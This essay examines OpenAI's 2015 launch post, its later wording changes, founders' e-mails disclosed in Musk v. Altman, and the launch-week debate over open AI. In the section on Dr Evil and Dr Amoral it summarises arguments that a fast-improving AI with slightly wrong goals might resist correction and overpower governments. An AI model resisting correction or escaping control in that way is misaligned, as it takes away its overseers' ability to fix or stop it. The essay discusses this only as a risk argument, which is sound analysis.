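# OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement and what became of its promises

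## What did OpenAI announce on 11 December 2015?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a charity. Its founders introduced it on Friday 11 December 2015 in a blog post of roughly 600 words, "Introducing OpenAI", signed by Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the OpenAI team. The post, which is still on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015), described a non-profit research company that would work for the benefit of humanity, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. The charity still exists and has called itself the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. But OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose along with its shareholders' interests. Whether OpenAI has kept its word depends a good deal on the exact wording of the launch post.

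### The field and the founders in 2015

By 2015 deep learning had made AI fashionable. Programmers had traditionally written a new algorithm by hand for each problem. In deep learning, they build a network with a great many adjustable numbers, show it examples, and let a training procedure change the numbers until the network mostly gives the right answers. With different data, the same general approach works for photographs, speech or translation. Researchers had worked on the idea for decades, mostly on the edge of the field. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman later recalled watching it rise from a "marginalized subfield" to one of the most important scientific advances of recent years.

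The results were impressive but narrow. According to Popular Science's launch-day article *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, a machine could identify people or answer questions but not both. OpenAI launched during the week of NIPS, then the biggest technical conference on AI. A reporter who had spent that week there wrote in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* that even matching a toddler's intelligence would probably take much more than deep learning had so far delivered.

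Much of this research went on inside a few large companies. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu, along with universities that had close commercial ties. The four companies were fairly open about their work. A few months later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reported in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) that their researchers regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Each company had also released free software for building machine-learning systems. Google's TensorFlow had come out only weeks before OpenAI's launch.

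The founders worried about who would control the most capable AI systems and who would benefit from them. In an interview that week with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Altman said OpenAI was not "a for-profit company, like a Google", and so did not have to think about enriching shareholders. He expected its AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, and he wanted everyone to be able to use it, not just Google. Google also employed many of the researchers in the field. Sutskever was a research scientist there when OpenAI recruited him, and he had worked with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known names in deep learning.

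Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups early money and advice. Elon Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had been warning publicly about AI for some time. According to a news report of the launch, preserved in News Sniffer's *Artificial intelligence*, he had told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe, which processes online payments.

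OpenAI's founders chose to make it a non-profit. A US non-profit can sell services, collect interest, pay its staff reasonable salaries and finish the year with a surplus. But it has no shareholders, and it must spend any surplus on its purpose rather than distribute it to founders, directors or donors. Donors to a charity like OpenAI therefore get no stake or dividend. In return for its tax exemption, a sizeable charity files a public return each year, Form 990, which sets out its finances and mission. A charity may also own a for-profit company, as OpenAI would from 2019.

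### The text and the people in it

The launch post opens by explaining what OpenAI is, what it is for and how it thinks AI should be distributed. OpenAI also admits there that the outcome is "uncertain" and hopes that all this "is what matters most to the best in the field", which seems aimed at prospective recruits. Three short sections follow, headed "Background", "Looking forward" and "OpenAI".

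The "Background" section describes two surprises in the history of AI. People once thought that a machine able to play chess would reveal how human-level intelligence works, but the solution turned out to be a search through an enormous number of moves, which was of little use for anything else. Then deep learning, an old technique, suddenly began to produce the best results on a wide range of problems. In "Looking forward", the authors expected researchers to keep reducing AI's limits until, "in the extreme case", it matched people at virtually every intellectual task. They said it was hard to fathom how much good or damage this could do.

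The last part of the argument is that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive, and that when it does, the world will need "a leading research institution" that puts a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI concluded that somebody should build one now, and that a non-profit was a natural candidate because it had no shareholders to satisfy. On this argument, the institution has to lead the field, because a non-profit that put humanity first but trailed Google could not fill the role. OpenAI did not explain how a non-profit would keep up with the richest companies in the world, apart from the money it announced at the end.

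The post listed Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. The other seven founding members were Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Wojciech Zaremba. Yoshua Bengio, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine, Alan Kay and Vishal Sikka were advisers. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and the post did not mention a chief executive.

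Six of the nine funders were individuals: Altman; Brockman; Musk; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn; Jessica Livingston, co-founder of Y Combinator; and Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal. The other three were Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm; the Indian technology company Infosys; and YC Research, a research charity that Y Combinator had set up. Some reports confused YC Research with Y Combinator. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015), republished from the news site Quartz, listed Y Combinator itself among the backers.

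### Seven claims

Seven statements in the launch post are specific enough to check against later events. The table uses the wording from copies of the post made on the day it was published.

| No. | Subject | Words of the launch post | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-profit status | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Fact, as of 2015, attached to a goal |
| 2 | Value for everyone | "our aim is to build value for everyone rather than shareholders" | Aim |
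| 3 | Publishing | "strongly encouraged to publish their work" | Promise, but only to encourage |
| 4 | Patents | "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world" | Promise |
| 5 | Collaboration | "We'll freely collaborate with others across many institutions" | Promise |
| 6 | Distribution of AI | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" | Belief about how AI should be |
| 7 | Money | "these funders have committed $1 billion" | Fact |

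Claims 2 to 5 seem to be promises rather than hopes, since the announcement switches from "hoping" to "will" within a few lines and its writers presumably noticed the difference. A strict reader could take them all as hopes because they come straight after the sentence "We're hoping to grow OpenAI into such an institution," but that seems too generous to OpenAI.

Claim 1 is in the present tense. OpenAI was a non-profit in December 2015, and the announcement described its research as "free from financial obligations", but it gave no duration for either. The claim is also about a *need* for financial return, so a research group that owed investors a return would contradict it, but a non-profit that happened to earn money would not.

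The aim in claim 2 begins with the words "As a non-profit", so it depends on claim 1. If OpenAI stopped being a non-profit, its stated reason for the aim would no longer apply, though people could still hold it to the aim on other grounds.

Claim 3 is weaker than people tend to remember. OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, but it did not promise that anything in particular would appear, and the "or" in "papers, blog posts, or code" means that any one of these forms would do. A laboratory that published a blog post about each system and withheld the code could plausibly say it had kept this promise. That would be much harder to say if it told its researchers not to publish.

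The plainest promise in the announcement is that OpenAI would share its patents, if it ever had any, but claim 4 does not specify what sharing means. OpenAI might let anybody use a patented invention free of charge, or it might only promise not to sue people who used it, perhaps with exceptions.

"Freely", in claim 5, could mean without charge or without restriction. In the same sentence, OpenAI said it expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies". Commercial partners were therefore part of the plan from the first day, so a later deal with a company does not by itself break any promise in the launch post, though the terms of the deal might.

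Claim 6 is the broadest and most loosely worded. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they believed AI should be an extension of individual human wills and should be widely and evenly spread, but they did not say that OpenAI would spread it. It is fair to expect people to act on a belief they state in the second paragraph of their founding announcement, but the claim does not specify how widely AI would have to be spread.

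Claim 7 says that funders had committed the money, which doesn't mean they had paid it. OpenAI said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the sum in the next few years, and it gave no figure for any single funder. Reporters dropped the distinction almost immediately. Higginbotham wrote of "the $1 billion donated", and Popular Science of a "billion dollar seed".

### What the authors did not promise

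The launch post does not use the phrase "open source". Software is open source when its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and many readers assumed that OpenAI had promised this for everything it made. On the evening of the launch, Higginbotham wrote in Fortune that "any advances" would become public. Five days later, Elektor's *OpenAI* (2015) said the organisation had promised to open-source its results, and Future Timeline's *OpenAI* (2015) explained "freely collaborate" as a plan to make the research open source.

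These readers had grounds for the idea. Altman used the words "open source" to Levy, and the name OpenAI suggests the same conclusion; Bostrom remarked that the new organisation had openness "explicitly built into its brand identity". He also pointed out that openness can refer to many things, including source code, data, scientific findings, safety techniques and an organisation's goals, and that each comes in degrees. The launch post mentions findings and code, but not training data or model weights, the numbers a trained model has learned, which let anyone who has them run the model independently. Few people outside the field would have noticed this omission in 2015.

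The announcement also did not promise that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. It expressed the belief that "the goal and the structure are right", which strongly endorses the structure but does not commit OpenAI to keeping it. It also did not say who would decide whether a change was acceptable. The wording of the blog post does not settle whether the founders bound themselves in some other way, in legal documents or in what they told donors.

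### The missing "safely"

The sentence behind claim 6 exists in two versions. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology and funded mainly by Musk, reproduced the whole launch post on its site on 11 December. That copy, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), states that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". In a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's own page, the sentence ends "as possible".

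The longer version, which includes the word "safely", is certainly the original. A blogger pasted the full text at 11:55 that night, and the word also appears in Durusau's *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) and in Popular Science, which quoted the sentence moments after publication. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reproduced the passage without a break the same day in *OpenAI and other news* (2015). AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) and MIT Technology Review printed the same words on 12 December, and Future Timeline still included them on the 16th.

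It is much less clear when the word was removed. No date for the change has come to light, nor has any explanation from OpenAI. Two early quotations hint that it may have been removed quickly. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), on a page dated 11 December, and Slate Star Codex, on 17 December, both have "as possible". However, both quotations were spliced together from separate sentences, and a writer making those cuts may well have smoothed out an awkward phrase too. Cutting only the last word would have left "as is possible", so it is a little odd that both writers arrived at OpenAI's current wording, though it is also the most ordinary way to say it in English. The evidence fits an edit in the first week as well as one made years later.

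OpenAI has made other small changes to the page. The copies made on launch day end with the Twitter name @open_ai and an e-mail address, while the 2026 page has @OpenAI and no address. Removing "safely", however, changes the meaning. In the original, OpenAI's founders wanted AI spread as widely as they safely could, which left them room to hold something back. Without the word, the only limit is what is possible. The current text therefore sets a stricter standard of openness, and a company that wanted to justify keeping a model private would do better to quote the original.

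The missing qualifier, "as is possible safely", is at least a partial answer to the best-known early criticism. Slate Star Codex argued that if careful researchers publish everything they find, the most careless developer in the world can use it to move ahead without testing. The quotation at the head of the argument did not include the qualifier, and the essay ended with the hope that OpenAI had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

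OpenAI still mentioned safety after it dropped the word "safely". On 20 June 2016 OpenAI (2016) gave its mission as building "safe AI" and ensuring that AI's benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". A later page about its mission used nearly the same wording, with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in place of "AI". (The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* discusses a different and much later change, the removal of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings.) The 2016 sentence makes safety a goal in its own right, whereas the launch post made it a condition on sharing. The aim also changed from distributing AI to distributing its benefits, which a company can do while keeping the technology itself.

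## Who wrote the announcement, and what was it meant to do?

Brockman and Sutskever signed the launch post, but much of its opening came from Musk. On the morning of 8 December 2015, three days before publication, he sent Altman three draft paragraphs and explained why they were worth the effort: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

The drafts became public because the founders fell out. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had abandoned the founding mission, and OpenAI responded by publishing some of the old e-mails. More came out at the trial in spring 2026. The U.S. District Court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. The jury sided with OpenAI that May, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

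Both sides chose what to release. In the main text of a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) quoted Musk's e-mail about the size of the funding commitment but cut the sentence "This is real" from the middle. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal. The founders also talked by telephone, so a gap in the e-mails proves little. The released e-mails are still good evidence, since their authors wrote them years before the lawsuit and so weren't trying to win it.

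### Altman's proposals

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he wanted somebody other than Google to develop it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some sort of non-profit so that "the tech belongs to the world". The people working on it would still get "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded. Musk's whole reply, two hours later, was "Probably worth a conversation".

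Altman set out a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it the safest. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

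From the start, the plan therefore left a small group to decide case by case how open to be. In October, Altman proposed a Safety Board, beginning with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). On 20 November, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

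By the launch, the founders had spent weeks discussing the sort of process that Slate Star Codex hoped they had. The only hint of it in the launch post was the word "safely".

### Which structure did Musk want?

In a message on 20 November, Altman described a Delaware non-profit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Musk disliked this structure. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator but supported by it, and he thought that paying researchers a non-profit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

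In a December 2024 timeline, OpenAI (2024) drew attention to this sentence by putting it under a heading about Musk questioning the non-profit. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt also cross-examined Musk about his early e-mails on a for-profit structure.

But in another e-mail to Altman that same month, Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code) with a clear focus on "strong AI distributed widely to humanity". The Verge dates the message only to November. Musk began it by praising a call with Brockman, and Brockman thanked him for a call on the 22nd, so Musk probably wrote it within days after his remark about a C corp. He still wanted revenue to exceed costs eventually, with any surplus going into the charity's reserves.

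Musk seems to have raised a for-profit company as one possibility and then settled on a charity. OpenAI's timeline includes a message from July 2017 in which Brockman reported Musk's view that a non-profit was "def the right one early on", though perhaps no longer. Musk presented the choice as much firmer at the trial, where he testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit "and I chose not to" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026, *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*). The November e-mails are consistent with that choice, but they also show that he had doubts just before making it.

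### A draft for researchers, and a name

Brockman sent Musk a link to an early draft of the blog post on 22 November. He said the message most needed to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely and shifted the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. He thought this was the best way to turn the group into "a leading research institution".

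That last phrase appears unchanged in the launch post. The published promise to collaborate freely "across many institutions" also resembles Brockman's plan. In November he had explained both the neutrality and the collaboration partly as a way to get started. That doesn't make either commitment insincere. A new laboratory without results has to offer researchers something else, and OpenAI could easily offer them unusual freedom to work with outsiders.

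Musk approved of the draft but wanted it less centred on Y Combinator and aimed more at ordinary readers, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He proposed a longer, more technical version for recruits, linked at the end of the public one. In the same reply, he asked to raise the funding figure from $100 million to $1 billion. The post of 11 December is written for both audiences, with its opening aimed at recruits and a history of AI that needs no technical knowledge.

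The group still needed a name. Musk first suggested Freemind, which he liked because it conveyed digital intelligence "freely available to all", in contrast to DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Altman suggested Axon or something related to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Musk later testified that the "open" in OpenAI stood for open source, Lopatto and Robertson reported. At the same trial, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told OpenAI's lawyers not to take inconsistent positions on where the name came from. The Freemind suggestion somewhat supports Musk's account, but his November message was about availability, and an AI can be available to everyone without its code being public.

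### Three versions of the opening

By 8 December Musk had changed his emphasis. He told Altman that everyone would read the opening summary and the press would mostly quote it, and he doubted whether Brockman "totally gets" that the release was meant to attract talent. This was a little unfair, since Brockman had written for researchers from the beginning and Musk himself had asked for something more popular. But he was right about the press, as both Higginbotham and MIT Technology Review quoted the opening lines.

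Altman sent back a revision about an hour after receiving Musk's draft. The table compares the draft and the revision with the text as Conn copied it on launch day.

| Subject | Musk, 8 December | Altman, an hour later | Published, 11 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial return | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | Same as Musk | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
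| Benefit of that freedom | Not mentioned | "focus on the maximal positive human impact" | "better focus on a positive human impact" |
| OpenAI's own part in spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | Not mentioned |
| Who should have AI | Its power should be "not overly concentrated" | "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
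| Drawback for recruits | "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" | Same as Musk | "the work is difficult" |

The Verge concluded that the final text did not stray far from Musk's draft, which is fair as far as the wording goes. His draft already contained "benefit humanity as a whole", "in the spirit of liberty" and the belief that "the goal and the structure are right". At the trial he claimed only to have "reviewed and drafted part of the announcement", which may understate his role in writing the opening. However, some of the smaller changes to his draft affect what OpenAI committed itself to.

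The published announcement replaced Musk's word "obligation" with "need", which made the claim more ambitious. An obligation is owed to somebody, such as a shareholder, but a laboratory can need money without owing anyone a return, for instance because it cannot pay for its computers. Musk's wording would have remained true of a non-profit that was desperate for income, as long as it had no investors, while the published wording would have become false. By OpenAI's own account, it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. Quite possibly nobody weighed any of this, and an editor simply found "unencumbered by an obligation" clumsy. The next sentence of the published text still describes the research as "free from financial obligations".

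The change to the sentence on distribution matters more. In both drafts, OpenAI itself was going to spread AI technology, which Musk called the "underlying philosophy of our company". The published post omits that role. Either draft would have been a much better text for holding OpenAI to spreading its technology.

The launch post also dropped the warning about power. Musk and Altman had both written that AI should not be concentrated, a fairly specific fear that a few people or one company would control it. The post replaced this with a hope that AI would be spread "broadly and evenly". "Evenly" was new, and on its face it sets a higher standard than the drafts did, since a technology can be free of control by a few people and still be distributed very unequally. But the published sentence doesn't mention power, so the reader has to guess what the founders feared.

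Neither draft contains the word "safely". Somebody added it between 8 and 11 December, and no e-mail explaining why has come to light. The addition fits better with the board veto Altman had proposed in November than with his view in June that wide distribution was itself the safe course.

### Counter-offers and pay

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk, at the 2026 trial, described Google in 2015 as having all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI. OpenAI could do little right away about money or computers, but it could try to recruit talent. On the morning of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind was going to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the conference then in progress, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000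 to $200,000 a year.

On the day OpenAI announced Sutskever as its research director, its co-chairs, Musk and Altman, were still checking that he would come. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to telephone anybody who was wavering. In an e-mail time-stamped shortly after noon, Altman replied that Sutskever was committed and "just gave his word". The announcement was due at 1.30 p.m. Pacific time. The e-mails show that Altman expected DeepMind to make counter-offers, but it is less clear how many it made.

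Brockman sent the first offer letters through YC Research in November, offering a salary of $175,000 a year. In return for advising Y Combinator, recruits would also get 0.25% of each group of start-ups it took on while they were there. The equity followed Altman's idea in June that researchers should have a financial upside that didn't depend on what they built, so that they would have less reason to put profit ahead of the mission.

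In a February 2016 e-mail to Musk, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised the pay of everyone on the founding team by $100,000, to $275,000, the day after the launch. It told them it would look after them financially as the laboratory succeeded, and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counter-offers. New recruits in February were getting $175,000 plus a yearly $125,000 performance bonus, which they could take in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock.

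Musk and Altman had planned to tell everyone that the pay was low, but whether it was low depended on the person. Schulman had an offer of $250,000 all-in from DeepMind and thought he could get $300,000, so OpenAI's revised salary was about the market rate for him even without the Y Combinator stock. Brockman valued 0.12% of that stock at about $125,000, which would make the founders' 0.25% worth around $260,000, though he admitted that it was hard to value. Zaremba had a verbal offer of roughly $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and OpenAI's salary and stock together came to less than half of that.

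The published post omitted the admission about pay. The raise would have made the admission awkward, and it may have been cut for that reason, but someone may have changed the line before Altman heard about DeepMind. The paragraph reads slightly oddly without it. In Musk's draft, the hope that the goal and the structure are "what matters most to the best in the field" clearly means that they should matter more than money. The published version contrasts them with difficult work instead, which few good researchers would consider a drawback.

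### A recruiting text can still be sincere

Despite Musk's remark about talent, private e-mails that recruits weren't reading suggest that the high-minded opening was more than a sales pitch. Altman wrote more than six months before the announcement that the technology should belong to the world, and Musk wrote to him in November that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to existence, "then action should follow belief". Altman was trying to win Musk's support and money at the time, and he knew Musk feared Google, so his e-mails were also meant to persuade. But both men kept using the same ideas after they had agreed to work together.

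The evidence that the founders were being calculating is stronger for openness than for the mission as a whole. In January 2016 Sutskever told the other founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and that OpenAI should become less open later. Together with the plans for a board veto, this suggests that the founders believed in spreading the benefits of AI and regarded open research as useful for now. A researcher who joined in December 2015 mainly for the open research could not have learned from the launch post that the founders saw it this way.

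The recruiting purpose also doesn't make the post less binding, at least morally, because people act on recruiting texts. A researcher deciding between OpenAI and Facebook might have given up several hundred thousand dollars a year partly because the founders wrote that the structure was right, and the founders wanted this effect. They also knew that the press would quote the opening and that the public would read it. They could hardly object if people outside the field took them at their word, especially as those readers could not see the private reservations until the e-mails began to appear in 2024.

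## What did the founders add in interviews that week?

In the fullest interview of the launch week, Altman promised much more than OpenAI had put in writing. Steven Levy's interview with him and Musk appeared on launch day in Backchannel, a technology publication on the blogging site Medium. Brockman also took part, according to Elektor. The quotations here come from excerpts reprinted by others. Scott Alexander reprinted a long excerpt, with a few cuts, on his blog Slate Star Codex to argue with it.

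### "Available to everyone"

Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Slate Star Codex quoted Altman as saying he expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". Altman added that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", then repeated the point about "any of the work that we do".

The launch post's promise to encourage publication would let OpenAI hold back its best system, but Altman's "anything" would not. He also called the work both open source and usable by everyone, which are different promises, because a company can let everyone use a program through a website while keeping the code to itself. On an ordinary reading, "anything" would cover trained models and their weights as well as papers. But Altman didn't list what he meant, and in 2015 he may have been thinking mainly of code.

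Altman did explain what other people could do with the work: "If you take it and repurpose it you don't have to share that." Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes. Altman was describing a more permissive arrangement, in which people can keep their changes private. Under it, even Google, which the founders wanted OpenAI to counterbalance, could take everything OpenAI released, improve it with its own data and computers, and keep the result secret.

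If OpenAI released everything to everyone, the founders' own companies would presumably have had the same access as their competitors. Tesla was already testing self-driving technology on public roads, and Y Combinator's start-ups could also have used free AI software. This is only an inference from Altman's general statement, since the passages in Slate Star Codex include nothing from either man about his own companies. They also give no estimate of how long the project would take. The timescale matters because the promise to release everything gets harder to keep as AI systems improve and can do more harm.

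Altman's promise also went further than the founders' private plans, which left them free to hold things back. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which legally created the charity three days before the interview, was also cautiously worded. Musk (2024) quotes its key sentence in *Complaint*, the first version of his lawsuit, which has OpenAI "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "When applicable" gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides what is applicable. Even Musk, who was trying to hold OpenAI to its early promises, claimed only that the founders had agreed on open source subject to "countervailing safety considerations".

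Altman was probably speaking loosely. But he was co-chair of the organisation, he said it twice, and his listeners did not know about the private reservations.

### Why many AIs might be safer than one

Musk told Levy that one school of thought favoured many AIs and another favoured a small number. "We think probably many is good," he said, according to Slate Star Codex. He also told Levy that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to give AI to as many people as possible, according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that Greenspun quotes in his blog post *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*. If everyone had AI powers, Musk reasoned, no one person or small group could have an AI superpower.

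According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk and Altman had discussed the same question over a small dinner in Palo Alto. They concluded that many competing systems would keep one another in check. Musk said they had wanted "something like a Linux version of AI", after the free operating system that anyone may copy and change. Isaacson's account, written almost eight years later, lacks the "probably" of 2015. But the idea dates back to at least June 2015, when Altman called a distributed future the safest one in an e-mail.

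The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build AI that surpasses human intelligence.
2. If there is only one such system, nothing can stop it when it goes wrong or when a bad person gets hold of it.
3. If nearly everyone has such a system, most of the systems will be in good hands, because most people are good.
4. The many good people and their AIs can contain the few bad ones, much as societies already contain criminals.
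5. It is therefore safer to give the technology to everyone, which OpenAI can do by releasing its work.

Steps 2 to 4 are close to what Altman told Levy. Step 1 combines his prediction in that interview with a view from his first e-mail to Musk about the project. He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI.

The argument is reasonable, but it relies on several assumptions that the founders did not defend in the quoted passages. One is that people with the same code would have roughly equal power. On launch day, Popular Science noted that the field's leaders included internet companies with "huge computing infrastructures". Someone with a thousand times as many computers could run the same program on a much larger scale, so free code alone would not make a student as powerful as Google.

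Another assumption is that defence can keep up with attack. If one malicious AI could do irreversible harm in an afternoon, a million well-behaved ones would help only if their owners noticed the attack and had an effective way to respond.

The argument also assumes that owners can control their AIs. Altman mentioned two dangers in a single powerful system: Dr Evil might get it, or it might go "off the rails" by itself. Having many systems helps more with the first danger than the second. If millions of people build on the same OpenAI code, their systems may share a flaw and fail in the same way. Isaacson described the safer alternative as a large number of "independent systems", but also said Musk wanted openness so that lots of people could build on OpenAI's source code, which would make their systems less independent than the phrase suggests.

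Musk seems to have wanted to solve the problem of control by tying AI closely to people. He told Levy that it was good to make AI "an extension of individual human will", almost the same phrase as in the launch post. Isaacson connects this idea with Neuralink, the company Musk later founded to link brains to computers. The solution is incomplete, since it describes the kind of AI Musk wanted without explaining how to build it.

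### Dr Evil and Dr Amoral

Levy asked Musk and Altman, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk called this an excellent question and said they had debated it quite a bit. Altman replied that he thought it far more likely that many AIs would stop "the occasional bad actors" than that the world would be safe with one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

Altman did not deny that Dr Evil would benefit, but argued that everybody else would too, and that Dr Evil would be much more dangerous if he owned the only powerful AI. This is a good reply to someone who wants a single AI, but a weaker one to someone who wants several careful laboratories to share their results with each other and keep them from the public. Altman introduced his answer as one of "a few different thoughts", so he may have had a reply to that as well.

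The reply did not persuade everyone. On 26 December, *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) asked whether we should make it easy for everyone to build a nuclear bomb, on the theory that more good people than bad would have one. It admitted that AI was a different sort of technology, but its writer said he had not worried about a killer AI before OpenAI existed and now he did. The analogy is useful because a nuclear bomb can deter an enemy who fears retaliation, but it can't stop another bomb from exploding. If AI is more like computer security, where the same tool can help an attacker break in or a defender find the hole first, Altman's argument is stronger.

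Alexander, in Slate Star Codex, feared that nobody would be able to control the first superintelligent AI. He would be delighted if anybody could, so he thought Dr Evil was the wrong villain to worry about. He suggested thinking instead about a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first and gains time by skipping the tests. Dr Good can hope to win only if the best researchers join him and get well ahead, and he gives away that lead if he publishes what they find.

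How serious this is depends on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control. In the "hard takeoff" Alexander described, an AI might be about as intelligent as a cow on 1 January and have solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 1 February. Millions of people would have no time to acquire AIs that could check each other. An AI with slightly wrong goals might also resist correction, so its developers would need to test it carefully and at length while it was still weak, and open release would let someone else skip that testing.

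Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly and people could control it. Many groups would then probably end up with AIs of about the same ability, and who owned them would matter. The disagreement was therefore more about what advanced AI would be like, which nobody knew in 2015, than about whether openness is good.

Alexander also asked exactly what the founders were afraid of. He thought that if a company became powerful gradually, the government would notice and regulate it or break it up. A company would be beyond control only if its AI could overpower the government before officials could react. But such an AI would have to improve extremely fast, and in that case, he argued, OpenAI's remedy of giving everyone AI would not help either.

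This argument is clever but relies on a rather optimistic view of governments. A company might take five years to gain enormous power through AI. That would be slow enough for others to catch up if they had the technology, but too fast for legislators who disagreed about what to do. In that case, the founders' fear of concentrated power and their remedy both seem reasonable.

Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a hard takeoff was unlikely because intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and a system has to interact with the world to gain knowledge. He also argued that early human-level AIs would use so many resources that their owners could hardly hide them. Dr Evil and Dr Amoral might well use open-source code, but governments, helped by other AIs and pressed by the public, could detect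 their secret projects and stop them. This explains who would do the stopping, which Altman's answer left out. It also shifts much of the burden from ordinary people with AIs to governments, which makes it a rather different case for openness from the one Levy heard.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critique, argued that OpenAI's shared results would make it easier to create more rivals to DeepMind, some of them less committed to safety. A Future of Life Institute post argued for a compromise between complete openness and complete secrecy, since both looked very bad. About three weeks after the launch, Sutskever privately e-mailed the other founders a version of Alexander's argument, which Willison (2024) reprinted.

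### How the press retold it

Most reporters that week worked from the launch post and had to shorten it. A blog post by pbokelly (2015), *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*, preserves part of Levy's introduction to his interview. Levy wrote that OpenAI "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free". That overstates the launch post, which does not mention royalties or promise to publish every result. But Altman had just told Levy that everything would be available to everyone, so the part about results is a fair summary of the interview.

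Higginbotham's statement in Fortune that any advances would become public is likewise closer to Altman's words than to the launch post. Her opening sentence says that "several technology giants have banded together to invest $1 billion", but most of the named funders were individuals, and they were giving to a charity rather than investing.

Three days after the launch, Lashinsky (2015) wrote in Fortune, in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, that the plan was to fund research "for non-commercial uses that can be widely shared". OpenAI had not ruled out commercial uses, so anyone who relied on Lashinsky would wrongly think it had broken its word as soon as it sold a product. He was more careful about the money, writing that the founders would spend "up to $1 billion" and increase spending slowly.

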